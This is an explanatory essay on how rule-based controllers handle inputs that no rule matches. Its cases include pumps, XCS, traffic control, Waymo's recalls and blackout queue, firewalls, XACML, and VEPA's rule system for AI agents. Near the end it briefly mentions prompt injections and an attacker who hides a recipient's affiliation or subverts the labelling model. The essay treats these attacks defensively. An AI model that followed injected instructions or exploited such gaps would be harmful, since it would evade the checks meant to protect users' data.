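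The original stretching method already has to store the training records, so Hühn and Hüllermeier tried a simpler fallback that gives each unmatched input the class of the most similar record. This nearest-neighbour method was more accurate than the original stretching on 35 of the 45 data sets.

It needs a way to compare differences in different units. The shaking pump is at 45 °C and 9 millimetres per second. Suppose the two closest records are one at 45 °C and 6.9 millimetres per second, where the pump should run, and one at 82 °C and 9, where it should stop. If 10 degrees count as much as 1 millimetre per second, the distances are 2.1 and 3.7, so the pump runs. If 20 degrees count as much, the second distance falls to 1.85, so the pump stops. The engineer can't tell from either record which scale is right for a failing bearing.

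In all these tests, the unmatched records came from the same source as the training records. Most were presumably rare cases of known conditions, or combinations that the rules had missed. The results are good evidence that stretching handles missed combinations better than a default class does, but they give little evidence of how it handles novelties.

### Interpolating between fuzzy rules

Stretching a rule always returns one of the existing conclusions. When the conclusions are numbers, a controller can also calculate a value between them, which is called fuzzy rule interpolation.

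Suppose the pump has a variable speed and two fuzzy rules. One sets the speed to 100% when vibration is about 2 millimetres per second, and the other sets it to 40% when vibration is about 8. "About 2" extends from 1 to 3 and "about 8" from 7 to 9, so neither rule is active at 4. Since 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8, the controller goes a third of the way from 100% to 40%:

100 + (4 − 2) / (8 − 2) × (40 − 100) = 80

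The pump therefore runs at 80%. More elaborate versions interpolate the whole shape of the fuzzy terms as well as their peaks.

Interpolation also removes the sudden jumps in output that other fallbacks leave. Across the gap in the MathWorks forum example, the output would rise steadily from 0 to 4.77 instead of staying at the mid-range value. At an input of −0.2, near the lower edge of the gap, it would be 0.48, close to the neighbouring rule's output.

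The method can't be used between "run" and "stop", because there is nothing halfway between them. It also needs a rule on each side of the input. Extending the same line beyond the second rule gives a speed of 0% at a vibration of 12 and an impossible −20% at 14. Finally, the method assumes that the right output changes smoothly from one rule to the next. If the pipework resonates when the pump runs at 80%, slowing the pump to that speed will make the shaking worse, even though both rules are correct.

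### How XCS creates a rule on the spot

XCS, a rule-learning system that Wilson introduced in 1995, changes its rules while it operates. Each rule also stores a prediction of the reward that its action will earn. Shoeleh, Majd and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems*, describe its cycle:

1. The system finds every rule that matches the current input.
2. If no rule matches, a step called covering creates a set number of rules that do, and adds them to the list.
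3. If the list is now too long, the system deletes other rules, taking into account how accurate and how experienced they are.
4. For each action that the matching rules propose, the system averages their predicted rewards, giving more weight to rules with a record of accurate predictions. It then chooses an action.
5. When the reward arrives, the system corrects the predictions of the rules that proposed the action.

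The first action after covering is a guess because covering takes only the condition from the input. *Tournament selection in zeroth-level classifier systems based on average reward reinforcement learning* (2016) describes this process in ZCS, a simpler relative of XCS. The new rule gets a random action and starts with the average strength of the existing rules, so neither its action nor its strength reflects experience of the new situation. *Autoencoding with a Classifier System* (2019) describes a later variant of XCS that also gives new rules random actions, and creates them whenever the matching rules offer too few different actions.

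ZCS also loosens the new rule's condition at random so that the rule can match more than one input. Suppose the pump's controller did this for normal temperature and high vibration, dropping each of the two conditions with probability 1/3. It would keep both with probability 4/9. With probability 2/9 it would keep only "high vibration", and the rule would then apply the same random action to warm temperature with high vibration, which no other rule covers. It would also match a hot, shaking pump and compete with the rule that stops the pump.

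The system is supposed to correct bad guesses through the reward. It moves each prediction P towards the reward R by a fixed fraction β:

new P = P + β × (R − P)

This works badly when the harm comes late. Suppose covering has produced the rule "normal and high: run" with a prediction of 500, β is 0.2, and the system receives a reward of 1,000 for every second the pump runs without an obvious fault. The prediction rises to 946 after ten seconds and 994 after twenty. When the bearings fail days later and the reward drops to 0, one correction lowers the prediction only to about 800. Running would still have a higher prediction than an untried rule at 500.

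Because XCS learns by trial and error, it also sometimes picks an action at random, which is fine in a simulation but could ruin a real pump. If the rule list is full, covering deletes existing rules to make room for new ones, which may leave other inputs without a matching rule.

Reichhuber and Tomforde (2022), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, criticise covering for ignoring the system's existing knowledge. They also note that XCS creates rules only in regions where inputs have occurred, which leaves it unprepared for new conditions. They suggest that a system predict the situations it is about to meet, check whether it has suitable rules, and create any that are missing.

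### Testing new rules in a simulation first

Organic Computing, the study of machines that adapt and organise themselves, offers a less risky way to learn. *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing* (Niederquell, 2018) describes the field's general design, in which one layer responds quickly to the surroundings and another revises the models those responses depend on.

*Organic Traffic Control* (Prothmann, 2011) applies the design to traffic lights. Cities can schedule different signal timings for rush hours and weekends, but some changes in traffic are hard to foresee. On Sunday 27 June 2010, traffic on a main road in Karlsruhe fell sharply during the afternoon because Germany was playing England in the World Cup. A timetable for an ordinary Sunday would not have fitted. Testing new timings on the street could make traffic worse, so Prothmann's controller tests them in a traffic simulation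 and passes the good ones to the part that runs the lights. The controller then tracks how they perform in real traffic.

The controller has to set the lights before the simulation finishes. Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner explain in *Using a Neural Network for Forecasting in an Organic Traffic Control Management* that when a new situation has no stored settings, the fast layer uses the best action it has while the slower layer searches for a better one. The controller can find that action by widening the nearest rule. If a rule covers 400 to 600 vehicles an hour from the north and 100 to 200 from the east, and the detectors count 650 and 180, the controller can raise the upper limit for the north to 650 and use that rule's timings. Unlike the random action in covering, this guess is based on experience of similar traffic. If the guess is poor, drivers wait longer at the lights until a tested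 rule replaces it.

Sommer and colleagues also tried to give the controller more warning. Their neural network forecast the traffic at a junction in Hamburg five minutes ahead with an error of under 5%, though they had not yet built it into the controller. They suggest that extra training on data from incidents might improve its forecasts of abnormal traffic. The forecasts may therefore be least reliable in the situations for which the controller has no rule.

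Testing a rule in simulation can also miss a mistake if the simulation's model is wrong. If the pump's engineer tested "normal and high: run" in a simulation where high vibration always came from knocks, the rule would pass. Tracking the rule's later performance could reveal the mistake, but only once the damage affected something the controller measures.

### Searching for bad situations in advance

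In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) search in advance for situations that a controller would handle badly. Their program, REGUARD, protects three controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers. All three are neural networks trained by reward, so only the protection is rule-based.

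REGUARD works in three stages:

1. It varies conditions such as bandwidth or the size of incoming jobs, looking for scenarios in which the controller does much worse than a good reference method under the same conditions. Searching for the controller's lowest score would often turn up network failures in which no method could do well.
2. It compares the controller's decisions in those scenarios with the reference method's, and marks the states in which the controller acted too aggressively or too cautiously.
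3. It learns short rules that recognise those states and correct the action.

In one scenario, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. One of the resulting rules flags a risk when a small job arrives, slow server 1 has a backlog, and fast server 9 would still have little to do after taking the job. Other rules determine which servers Park may use. When no protective rule matches, REGUARD leaves the controller's action unchanged by default. The controller's neural network still responds to the input, whereas the pump's default action is the same whatever the reading.

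The search found scenarios in which the controllers lost 43% to 64% of the performance they could have achieved. On scenarios that Hè and colleagues had set aside for testing, the first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the loss. The rules also reduced the much smaller losses in normal conditions, while retraining the networks tended to increase them. Repeatedly searching for the protected controllers' remaining weaknesses and relearning the rules reduced the losses further. For Sage, the average loss in the scenarios found fell from 63.8% to 15.3% after one round and 3.8% after two.

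The rules protected less well against some scenarios that REGUARD had not found itself. In scenarios from another search program, Indago, they removed only 22% of Pensieve's loss and 36% of Park's. A search can therefore miss kinds of failure that a different search would find.

The search also covers only the conditions that people allow it to vary. Operators define which scenarios count as realistic, so a mistaken limit can hide a hazard, as a false constraint can in a completeness check. A search over temperature and vibration alone would not have found the boiling fluid. If the engineer had included the fluid's properties in a good simulation, the search might have found the problem before the plant lost any bearings.

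### When a filled gap no longer looks like a gap

All these methods can make a novelty harder to notice. With the noise default, a simple count of noise labels reveals constant shaking. If covering instead creates the rule "normal and high: run" from the first reading, all later readings match it, so the count of unmatched inputs stays near zero and never triggers its alarm. A completeness check finds one fewer gap, and a program that looks for new classes among unmatched inputs has nothing to cluster.

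The new rule turns the gap into a wrong match, which is a silent misclassification, and there are fewer ways to discover it than under the noise default. Stretching the nearest rule leaves the written rules unchanged, so a completeness check would still find the gap, but the log would show an ordinary "run".

The controller can avoid much of this by acting on its guess but recording that no confirmed rule applied. It could log "run, vibration condition dropped", and the alarm could keep counting such readings as unmatched. A completeness check could leave out provisional rules, just as it leaves out a default rule.

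XCS already counts how often it has updated each rule, and this count looks suitable as a mark. Reichhuber and Tomforde propose using these counts to find regions where a system knows little. But a high count doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed the rule. The shaking pump would add 86,400 updates in a day, all from one event that nobody had investigated. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of XCS that stores past experiences and learns again from random samples of them, which speeds up learning in simple tasks. Each repetition also raises the count, although it adds no new evidence. For the pump, a safer test would be the number of separate episodes that a mechanic had checked.

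An engineer can also restrict what a provisional rule may do. REGUARD changes Sage's sending rate only by a small fixed step, and for Park it chooses the server that Park ranks highest among those the rules allow. The pump's engineer could prevent a provisional rule from overriding the "hot" rule, or limit it to the combination that prompted it, so that a guess about one gap isn't applied to another. The rule could also expire unless somebody confirmed it, much as the legal program's temporary rules remain temporary until an expert reviews them.

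These limits have drawbacks, because a heavily restricted guess may be too weak to help and a mark is useful only if somebody reads it. For warm temperature and medium vibration, the drawbacks are probably small. The neighbouring readings are harmless, stretching the nearest rule keeps the pump running, and a mechanic could turn the guess into an ordinary rule after one visit. At normal temperature and high vibration, stretching the nearest rule also keeps the pump running, but the bearings last only if the mechanic sees the mark in time.

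## What the controller should do once it reports unknown

An "unknown" label makes a machine safer only if it leads to an action. There are six common fallback actions, and each is safe only under certain conditions:

| Fallback action | Safe when | A case where it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal | the normal action also suits the new situation | a pump shaking its bearings apart |
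| Hold the last output | the right output hardly changes while the gap lasts | a car entering a bend |
| Slow down | lower speed reduces the harm or leaves time to stop | a car driving into deep water |
| Stop | the machine is safe at rest and blocks nobody | an aircraft in flight |
| Switch to a simpler, verified controller | that controller covers the hazard and can still avoid it | an emergency brake that starts too late |
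| Ask a person | the machine can wait safely and the answer comes in time | a defibrillator during fibrillation |

### Continuing, holding or slowing down

For a pump that is already running, continuing as normal is the same as holding the last output. But a car that continues as normal keeps following its lane, while a car that holds its last output keeps the steering wheel at the same angle. If a car enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 30 metres per second (67 mph) with the wheel held straight, it drifts 0.9 metres sideways after one second and 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, after two. Holding the last output can therefore cover a sensor dropout of a fraction of a second, but not one of two seconds.

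Holding is also right when a command stays in force until somebody replaces it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a problem of this kind in 2026. Its incidents in 2025 and 2026 are useful as evidence about fallback actions, although its system is not purely rule-based and no public evidence shows that a noise label caused any of them.

*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver who lost sight of the officer would normally keep waiting.

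Slowing down makes a collision less violent and shortens the distance needed to stop. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (45 mph), but only 10 metres from half that speed. The controller still needs a rule for when to stop completely.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impossible to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A better label would not have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

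### Stopping and the minimal risk condition

A pump can usually stop, unless something else depends on its flow, such as a furnace that needs cooling water. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its designers must provide a way to control it even when sensors fail.

A car can stop, but where it stops matters. Suppose a car on a busy road loses one of its sensors. If it brakes at once, it stops within a few seconds but blocks the lane. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use that lane and the car stays there for half an hour, about 500 vehicles have to stop or steer around it. If the car instead drives 500 metres to a lay-by at 10 metres per second, it spends 50 seconds moving without that sensor and then blocks nobody. The lay-by is probably the better choice if the remaining sensors still show the road ahead.

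The car should aim for what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Under the standard's levels of driving automation, a level 4 system has to reach this condition without human help, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

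The "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is relative to the car's options, so even a bad stop might qualify if the car had nothing better. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for four years that the standard should limit how risky the final state may be. For a car waiting for remote help, Smith asks whether it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs in level 3. Smith also regrets that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which could describe a stop that still leaves a lot of risk.

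### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, thoroughly checked one is ready to take over. A switch monitors the machine and selects which controller's commands to use. Engineers can then use a complex controller they can't fully verify, provided they can verify the simple controller and the switch.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the switch checks the situation 50 times a second, the car travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the switch must act when at least 10.2 metres are left. If it checks only twice a second, it must act when at least 15 metres are left.

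Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, tested a similar design in a simulation of a car turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. A neural network controls the accelerator, and a conventional controller operates the brakes. The switch is a list of rules that applies the brakes when a collision would otherwise be inevitable, based on the positions and speeds of both vehicles and the point where their routes cross. During training, the network receives a penalty each time the rules apply the brakes, so it learns to cross without triggering them.

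The switch can work without detecting that an input is unfamiliar to the network. If such an input leads the network to output a dangerous action, the rules still detect the coming collision and brake. The design can therefore protect against some silent misclassifications, where an action attached to the "unknown" label would never run because the label doesn't appear.

However, the rules check only for a collision with one oncoming vehicle, so they would not brake for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A fault in a shared sensor could give both controllers wrong data. The backup must also be on, and Volvo's automatic braking was switched off in the Tempe crash.

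For the pump, the simple controller could be a device that cuts the motor when vibration stays above 7 millimetres per second for a minute. It would need no temperature reading and no list of known conditions. It would have stopped the shaking pump, but it would not have detected the dissolving seals.

### The San Francisco blackout

Asking a person can help because people can recognise situations that no rule covers, but they need time and good information. The pilots of Air France 447 had little of either. A car that can stop and wait safely gives people more time.

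On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that they successfully passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

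A car could also ask a person to confirm that its planned action was safe. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that remote staff send the car advice rather than drive it, and the car then normally proceeds. In the blackout, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer stopped, some at junctions, and added to the congestion.

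San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to have its cars taken off the road after the city heard they were blocking some emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo had a poor system for handling more requests than its staff could answer. Three days after the blackout, Waymo blamed a backlog of requests and did not mention lost connections or rejected advice.

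The 7,000 crossings show that the rule for dark signals worked in many places, but we can't calculate a success rate because Waymo did not publish the number of requests or of stuck cars. Even with a high success rate, stuck cars could have caused serious trouble. If 70 more attempts had ended with a stuck car, the success rate would have been 99%, but cars would still have obstructed traffic 70 times.

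### A queue for remote help

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a backlog like this can form. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote staff, who each take a minute to answer a request. Together, the staff can answer ten requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every five hours, so about 3.3 requests arrive each minute. About three cars are stopped at any moment, each for roughly a minute. If the requests are independent, more than ten arrive in the same minute only about once a day, and the staff soon catch up.

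Suppose the power then fails in an area containing 300 of the cars, and each of them sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. If they all kept moving, they would send 30 requests a minute, three times as many as the staff can answer.

The line eventually stops growing because a stopped car sends no new requests. If we ignore the other 700 cars, the staff answer ten cars a minute and take 30 minutes to get through all 300. Each car therefore drives for ten minutes and then stands still for 20. At any moment, 100 cars are moving and 200 are stopped.

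The same calculation for other numbers of cars gives these averages, leaving out chance variation:

| Cars in the dark area | Moving | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 | 91 | 9 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 600 | 100 | 500 |

The staff can keep up with about 110 cars. Beyond that, each extra car in the area without power means one more stopped car. An engineer who tested the system with one car, or in a power cut that affected 20, would find that it worked well. Waymo says its confirmation requests, which it introduced as an early precaution, had been effective in smaller outages.

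Congestion can worsen the backlog. If blocked streets make each request take two minutes to resolve instead of one, only 50 of the 300 cars are moving at any moment. Smith warns that a badly managed queue can cause this kind of spiralling delay, and notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

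Doubling the staff to 20 or halving how often the cars send requests would leave 100 cars stopped instead of 200. If the cars sent requests a quarter as often, the staff could keep up and only about seven cars would be stopped at a time. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

This makes sense because all the requests have the same cause. Once a person has confirmed that the power is out across a district, that fact can go to every car there, and nobody has to confirm it again at each junction. The risk is that a mistaken confirmation also reaches every car at once.

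Regulators can send shared instructions too. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026) announced state rules that set standards for remote staff. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also let local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles may not enter and must leave if already inside. Declaring a zone early in a blackout would keep more cars from joining the queue, but those already inside would still have to cross dark junctions to leave.

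The pump's plant could have the same problem. Suppose it has 50 pumps and one mechanic, who needs 15 minutes to inspect each. If the new fluid reaches all 50 on the same morning and they all report "unknown", the last pump waits more than 12 hours. Stopping every pump while it waits would shut down the plant, but keeping them all running would leave the last one shaking all day. A trial with one pump would reveal neither problem, because the mechanic could inspect it promptly.

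### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars stood still in the blackout when they should have kept moving. In 2026, they drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction.

Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reported 13 cases of its cars driving through work zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs closing a ramp, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries.

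According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. A system that overlooks a sign has nothing to report as unknown, so a fallback action helps only if something else triggers it. The filing attributes the Bay Area cases to the system wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car that recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding another hazard had the right label and took the wrong action. The filing doesn't give the number of the seven cases that were like this.

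Waymo's June remedy addressed both problems. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed a car that detected it might be in a construction zone, so the car no longer had to be certain before it acted. The company resumed freeway driving from 25 June, and every affected vehicle had the update by 29 June.

Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company released another update on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It again reported no collisions or injuries.

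These counts can't be converted to rates because none of the filings or reports includes the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Like the pump controller's 99% accuracy, that average could hide poor performance in a rare situation such as a closed lane.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, without waiting for a crash. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV pointed to three cars that entered a closed stretch of Route 101 on 5 November, and to another that tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

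Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban. The DMV has given no date.

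The interim remedy for the November recall is to keep the cars off freeways. After the flood, Waymo similarly restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions don't depend on the car recognising the hazard, but the company has to know in advance where the hazard might be. A map that shows every freeway may not show a lane that workers closed an hour ago, so Waymo has to give up every freeway trip to avoid the few that would meet a closed lane.

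## Default allow and default deny in security rules

The case for a noise default depends on unmatched inputs being mostly harmless accidents. That assumption fails when someone chooses the input deliberately, because a person who knows the default can pick an input that no rule matches.

Suppose an office door opens for any badge its reader can't recognise. The managers chose this default after investigating 10,000 unrecognised badges and finding that all were worn-out staff cards. By the reasoning used for the pump, the true share of intruders was then probably below 0.03%. But if a burglar learns that a blank card opens the door, the next unrecognised badge may well be the burglar's. The 10,000 cases involved only staff with worn cards, so they can't be used to predict what a burglar will do after learning how the door works.

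A gap's rarity is also no longer reassuring when someone can trigger the gap deliberately. If a staff card wears out only once a year, the managers might reasonably ignore the problem, but a burglar can cause it every night by using a blank card.

### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored data. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Saltzer and Schroeder credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, now often called default deny, the system refuses every request unless a rule permits it. A system with default allow permits every request unless a rule forbids it.

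They argue that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the things in it, and that refusing access to those is safer. They also argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to keep out somebody who should get in, which people quickly detect. If the mechanism instead forbids access, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should stay out, a silent misclassification that may go unnoticed in normal use.

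Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that people doing ordinary work don't usually try improper routes into a system. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that no such route exists.

### One firewall under both defaults

A firewall checks traffic between networks against a list of rules. Each connection goes to a particular computer and to a numbered port on it, which usually belongs to one service. Suppose an office with 50 computers has three rules for connections from the internet:

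1. Allow connections to the web server on port 443.
2. Allow connections to the mail server on port 25.
3. Block connections to any computer on port 445, which is for file sharing.

Each computer has 65,536 port numbers, so there are 3,276,800 possible destinations. The rules cover 52 of them, and the default decides the rest.

| Incoming connection | Default allow | Default deny |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opens the website | allow (rule 1) | allow (rule 1) |
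| A stranger tries file sharing | block (rule 3) | block (rule 3) |
| A stranger tries a test database that an employee set up last week | allow | block |
| A supplier tries the office's new ordering service, on its own port | allow | block |
| A stranger sends harmful input to the website | allow (rule 1) | allow (rule 1) |

The administrator did not know about the test database or the ordering service when writing the rules. Default allow exposes the database, and a program that tries 1,000 destinations a second would find it in under an hour. Default deny protects the database but blocks the supplier, who will probably phone to complain. Neither default helps with the harmful input to the website, because rule 1 wrongly matches that connection and the default applies only when no rule matches.

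The effect of a typing error in the same list depends on the default. With default deny, typing 434 instead of 443 in rule 1 takes the website offline, and customers complain the same day. The error also opens port 434, but probably no program is listening there. With default allow, typing 454 instead of 445 in rule 3 lets strangers reach the office's shared files, and everything else keeps working.

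People don't notice every refusal, however. If the firewall blocks a nightly backup, the office may find out only when it needs the backup.

NIST, the US standards institute, recommends default deny in its *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* because computers, networks and applications keep changing. It warns that deciding which addresses to block is slow and error-prone, since an unwanted party's address often changes. NIST says organisations generally use looser rules for outgoing connections, because most of them let their staff use a wide range of outside services.

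### No matching rule and a failed check

XACML is a standard language for access rules, published by the industry body OASIS. One program evaluates the rules and returns a decision, and another enforces it. The decision can be "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" or "Indeterminate". "NotApplicable" means no policy applies to the request. "Indeterminate" means the program could not evaluate the request, for example because of a network error, a division by zero or missing information.

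The standard defines three kinds of enforcing program:

| Decision | Deny-biased | Permit-biased | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | allow | allow | allow |
| Deny | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| NotApplicable | refuse | allow | undefined |
| Indeterminate | refuse | allow | undefined |

Suppose the only rule for a payroll file denies access to anyone whose account status is "suspended". A suspended employee requests the file, but the request doesn't include a status. By default, XACML treats the missing status as an empty list. The list doesn't contain "suspended", so the test fails, as it would in Cohen's rule learner, and XACML returns "NotApplicable".

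The rule's author can instead mark the status as required. The decision is then "Indeterminate", which is more accurate, but a permit-biased program still opens the file. A deny-biased program refuses the suspended employee, but also everyone else, because no rule in the policy permits anyone.

With the base kind, the developer has to choose how to handle "NotApplicable" and "Indeterminate". Allowing the first and refusing the second would admit employees in good standing and keep out anyone whose status is missing. An attacker who could make status checks fail could then lock out the whole staff. Under a permit-biased program, the same attacker could give suspended employees access to the file.

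When combining rules, XACML can also record what a failed rule might have decided. The payroll rule could only have denied access, so its result is "Indeterminate{D}". But the standard removes that detail from the final decision, so the enforcing program receives no indication that the failed rule was a prohibition. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor that doesn't depend on XACML's file format, keeps the same four decisions.

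### Unknown fields in rules for AI agents

AI agents are programs built on language models that can read files, send messages and run commands. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of rules that allows or refuses an agent's actions and changes as people report its mistakes.

A language model first turns each action into a record with fields for actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Every field takes a value from a fixed list, and the model should enter "unknown" if the evidence doesn't establish one. The rules test these values. For example, one rule blocks sending confidential data to an external recipient. If no rule matches, the rule set abstains and a separate fallback may decide.

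VEPA's rules can check that a value is on a list or that it is not, and they treat "unknown" as an ordinary value. Suppose a rule allows a message if the recipient's affiliation is not on the list {external}. "Unknown" isn't on that list, so the rule matches and the message is sent. An attacker could therefore receive the message by hiding their affiliation, without having to pose as a colleague. A pump with the rule "run if the temperature is not hot" would likewise run when its sensor stopped reporting.

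Nguyen and colleagues solve this by adding "unknown" to the list of excluded values. The rule then allows the message only if the recipient is neither external nor unknown. The rule could instead allow the message only if the recipient is internal.

Leaving "unknown" off the list has the opposite effect in a rule that refuses. "Refuse if the authorization is not on the list {approved}" also matches an unknown authorization, so the agent can't act. Adding "unknown" to that list would stop the rule from matching and send the action to the fallback, which might allow it. The same change that makes permissions safer can therefore weaken prohibitions.

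### How VEPA changes its rules

After each batch of actions, people or other sources of feedback supply the right answer for some of them. A language model proposes changes to the rules, and an ordinary program checks each proposal for conflicts. For example, the model might propose allowing every action with approved authorization. An approved message that sends confidential data to an outsider would match both this rule and the earlier refusal, so the checker would reject the proposal and return that message as an example. The model might then limit its rule to internal recipients.

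The checker detects contradictions but not gaps. VEPA tries up to 30 proposals per update and gives each two scores, one for how many reported mistakes it repairs and one for how many correct decisions it preserves. It keeps the proposal whose lower score is highest, so one that fixes every mistake but breaks the correct decisions ranks poorly.

A rule that passes still has no effect until enough past cases support it. With no contradicting cases, it needs 13 supporting ones. With one contradicting case it needs about 32, and with two about 51. These numbers come from the probability that the rule is wrong more than 5% of the time. If every error rate was equally likely at the start, that probability after s supporting cases and no contradictions is

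0.95^(s + 1)

This probability is 51% after 12 cases and 49% after 13, and VEPA activates the rule once it falls to 50% or less. A newly active rule may therefore have almost an even chance of exceeding the 5% limit. Nguyen and colleagues chose this threshold so that the rule set would grow quickly. With a threshold of 5%, a rule would need 58 cases before activation. An operator can set a stricter threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, which makes sense if wrongly allowing an action does more harm than wrongly refusing one.

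The calculation estimates how often the rule will be wrong if future cases resemble past ones. As with the office door's 10,000 badges, the weakness is that an attacker can look for cases in which the rule is wrong. The estimate is also optimistic because VEPA may count the cases that prompted the rule as evidence for it.

### VEPA's results

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded examples of agent behaviour from three public collections, revealing the right answer for half of them after each round. They scored decisions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to allowing and refusing. LiSA and AGrail keep their guidance in ordinary language for a language model to apply, while RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree learn rules without one. With the collections mixed together, the results were:

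| Program | F1 after the last round | Earlier correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

The F1 scores cover only actions that VEPA's active rules decided, although the other programs judged the same actions. When tested on each collection separately, VEPA's rules decided between 80% and 89% of new actions by the end. In another test, a language model judged the rest and was told to refuse anything too ambiguous to justify allowing. That combination also beat the other programs, but the language model's decisions lack the consistency of the rules.

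Removing the checker lowered F1 by 0.13, and removing the requirement for supporting cases lowered it by 0.03. In one test, the researchers corrupted 10% of the feedback on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. VEPA still reached 0.83, slightly above the next best program's 0.81.

The actions were recordings, so no attacker could study VEPA's rules and adapt to them. The language model that fills in the records is also an obvious target. If it lists an external recipient as internal, the rules will give a consistent answer based on a false description. No rule can detect a danger that none of the fields can express.

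### What default deny costs

Default deny blocks legitimate work whenever the rule writer forgot to allow it or circumstances have changed since. For example, some firewalls block all traffic that uses ICMP, a protocol for network errors and diagnostics. NIST says this often makes faults harder to diagnose and slows the network.

The people affected then press for an exception, which may be too broad. Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017), in *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, found that administrators often grant too much access when they clear a refusal, and that the fix introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases. In the office, an administrator under pressure from an angry supplier might open all 65,536 ports on the ordering server instead of finding the one it needs.

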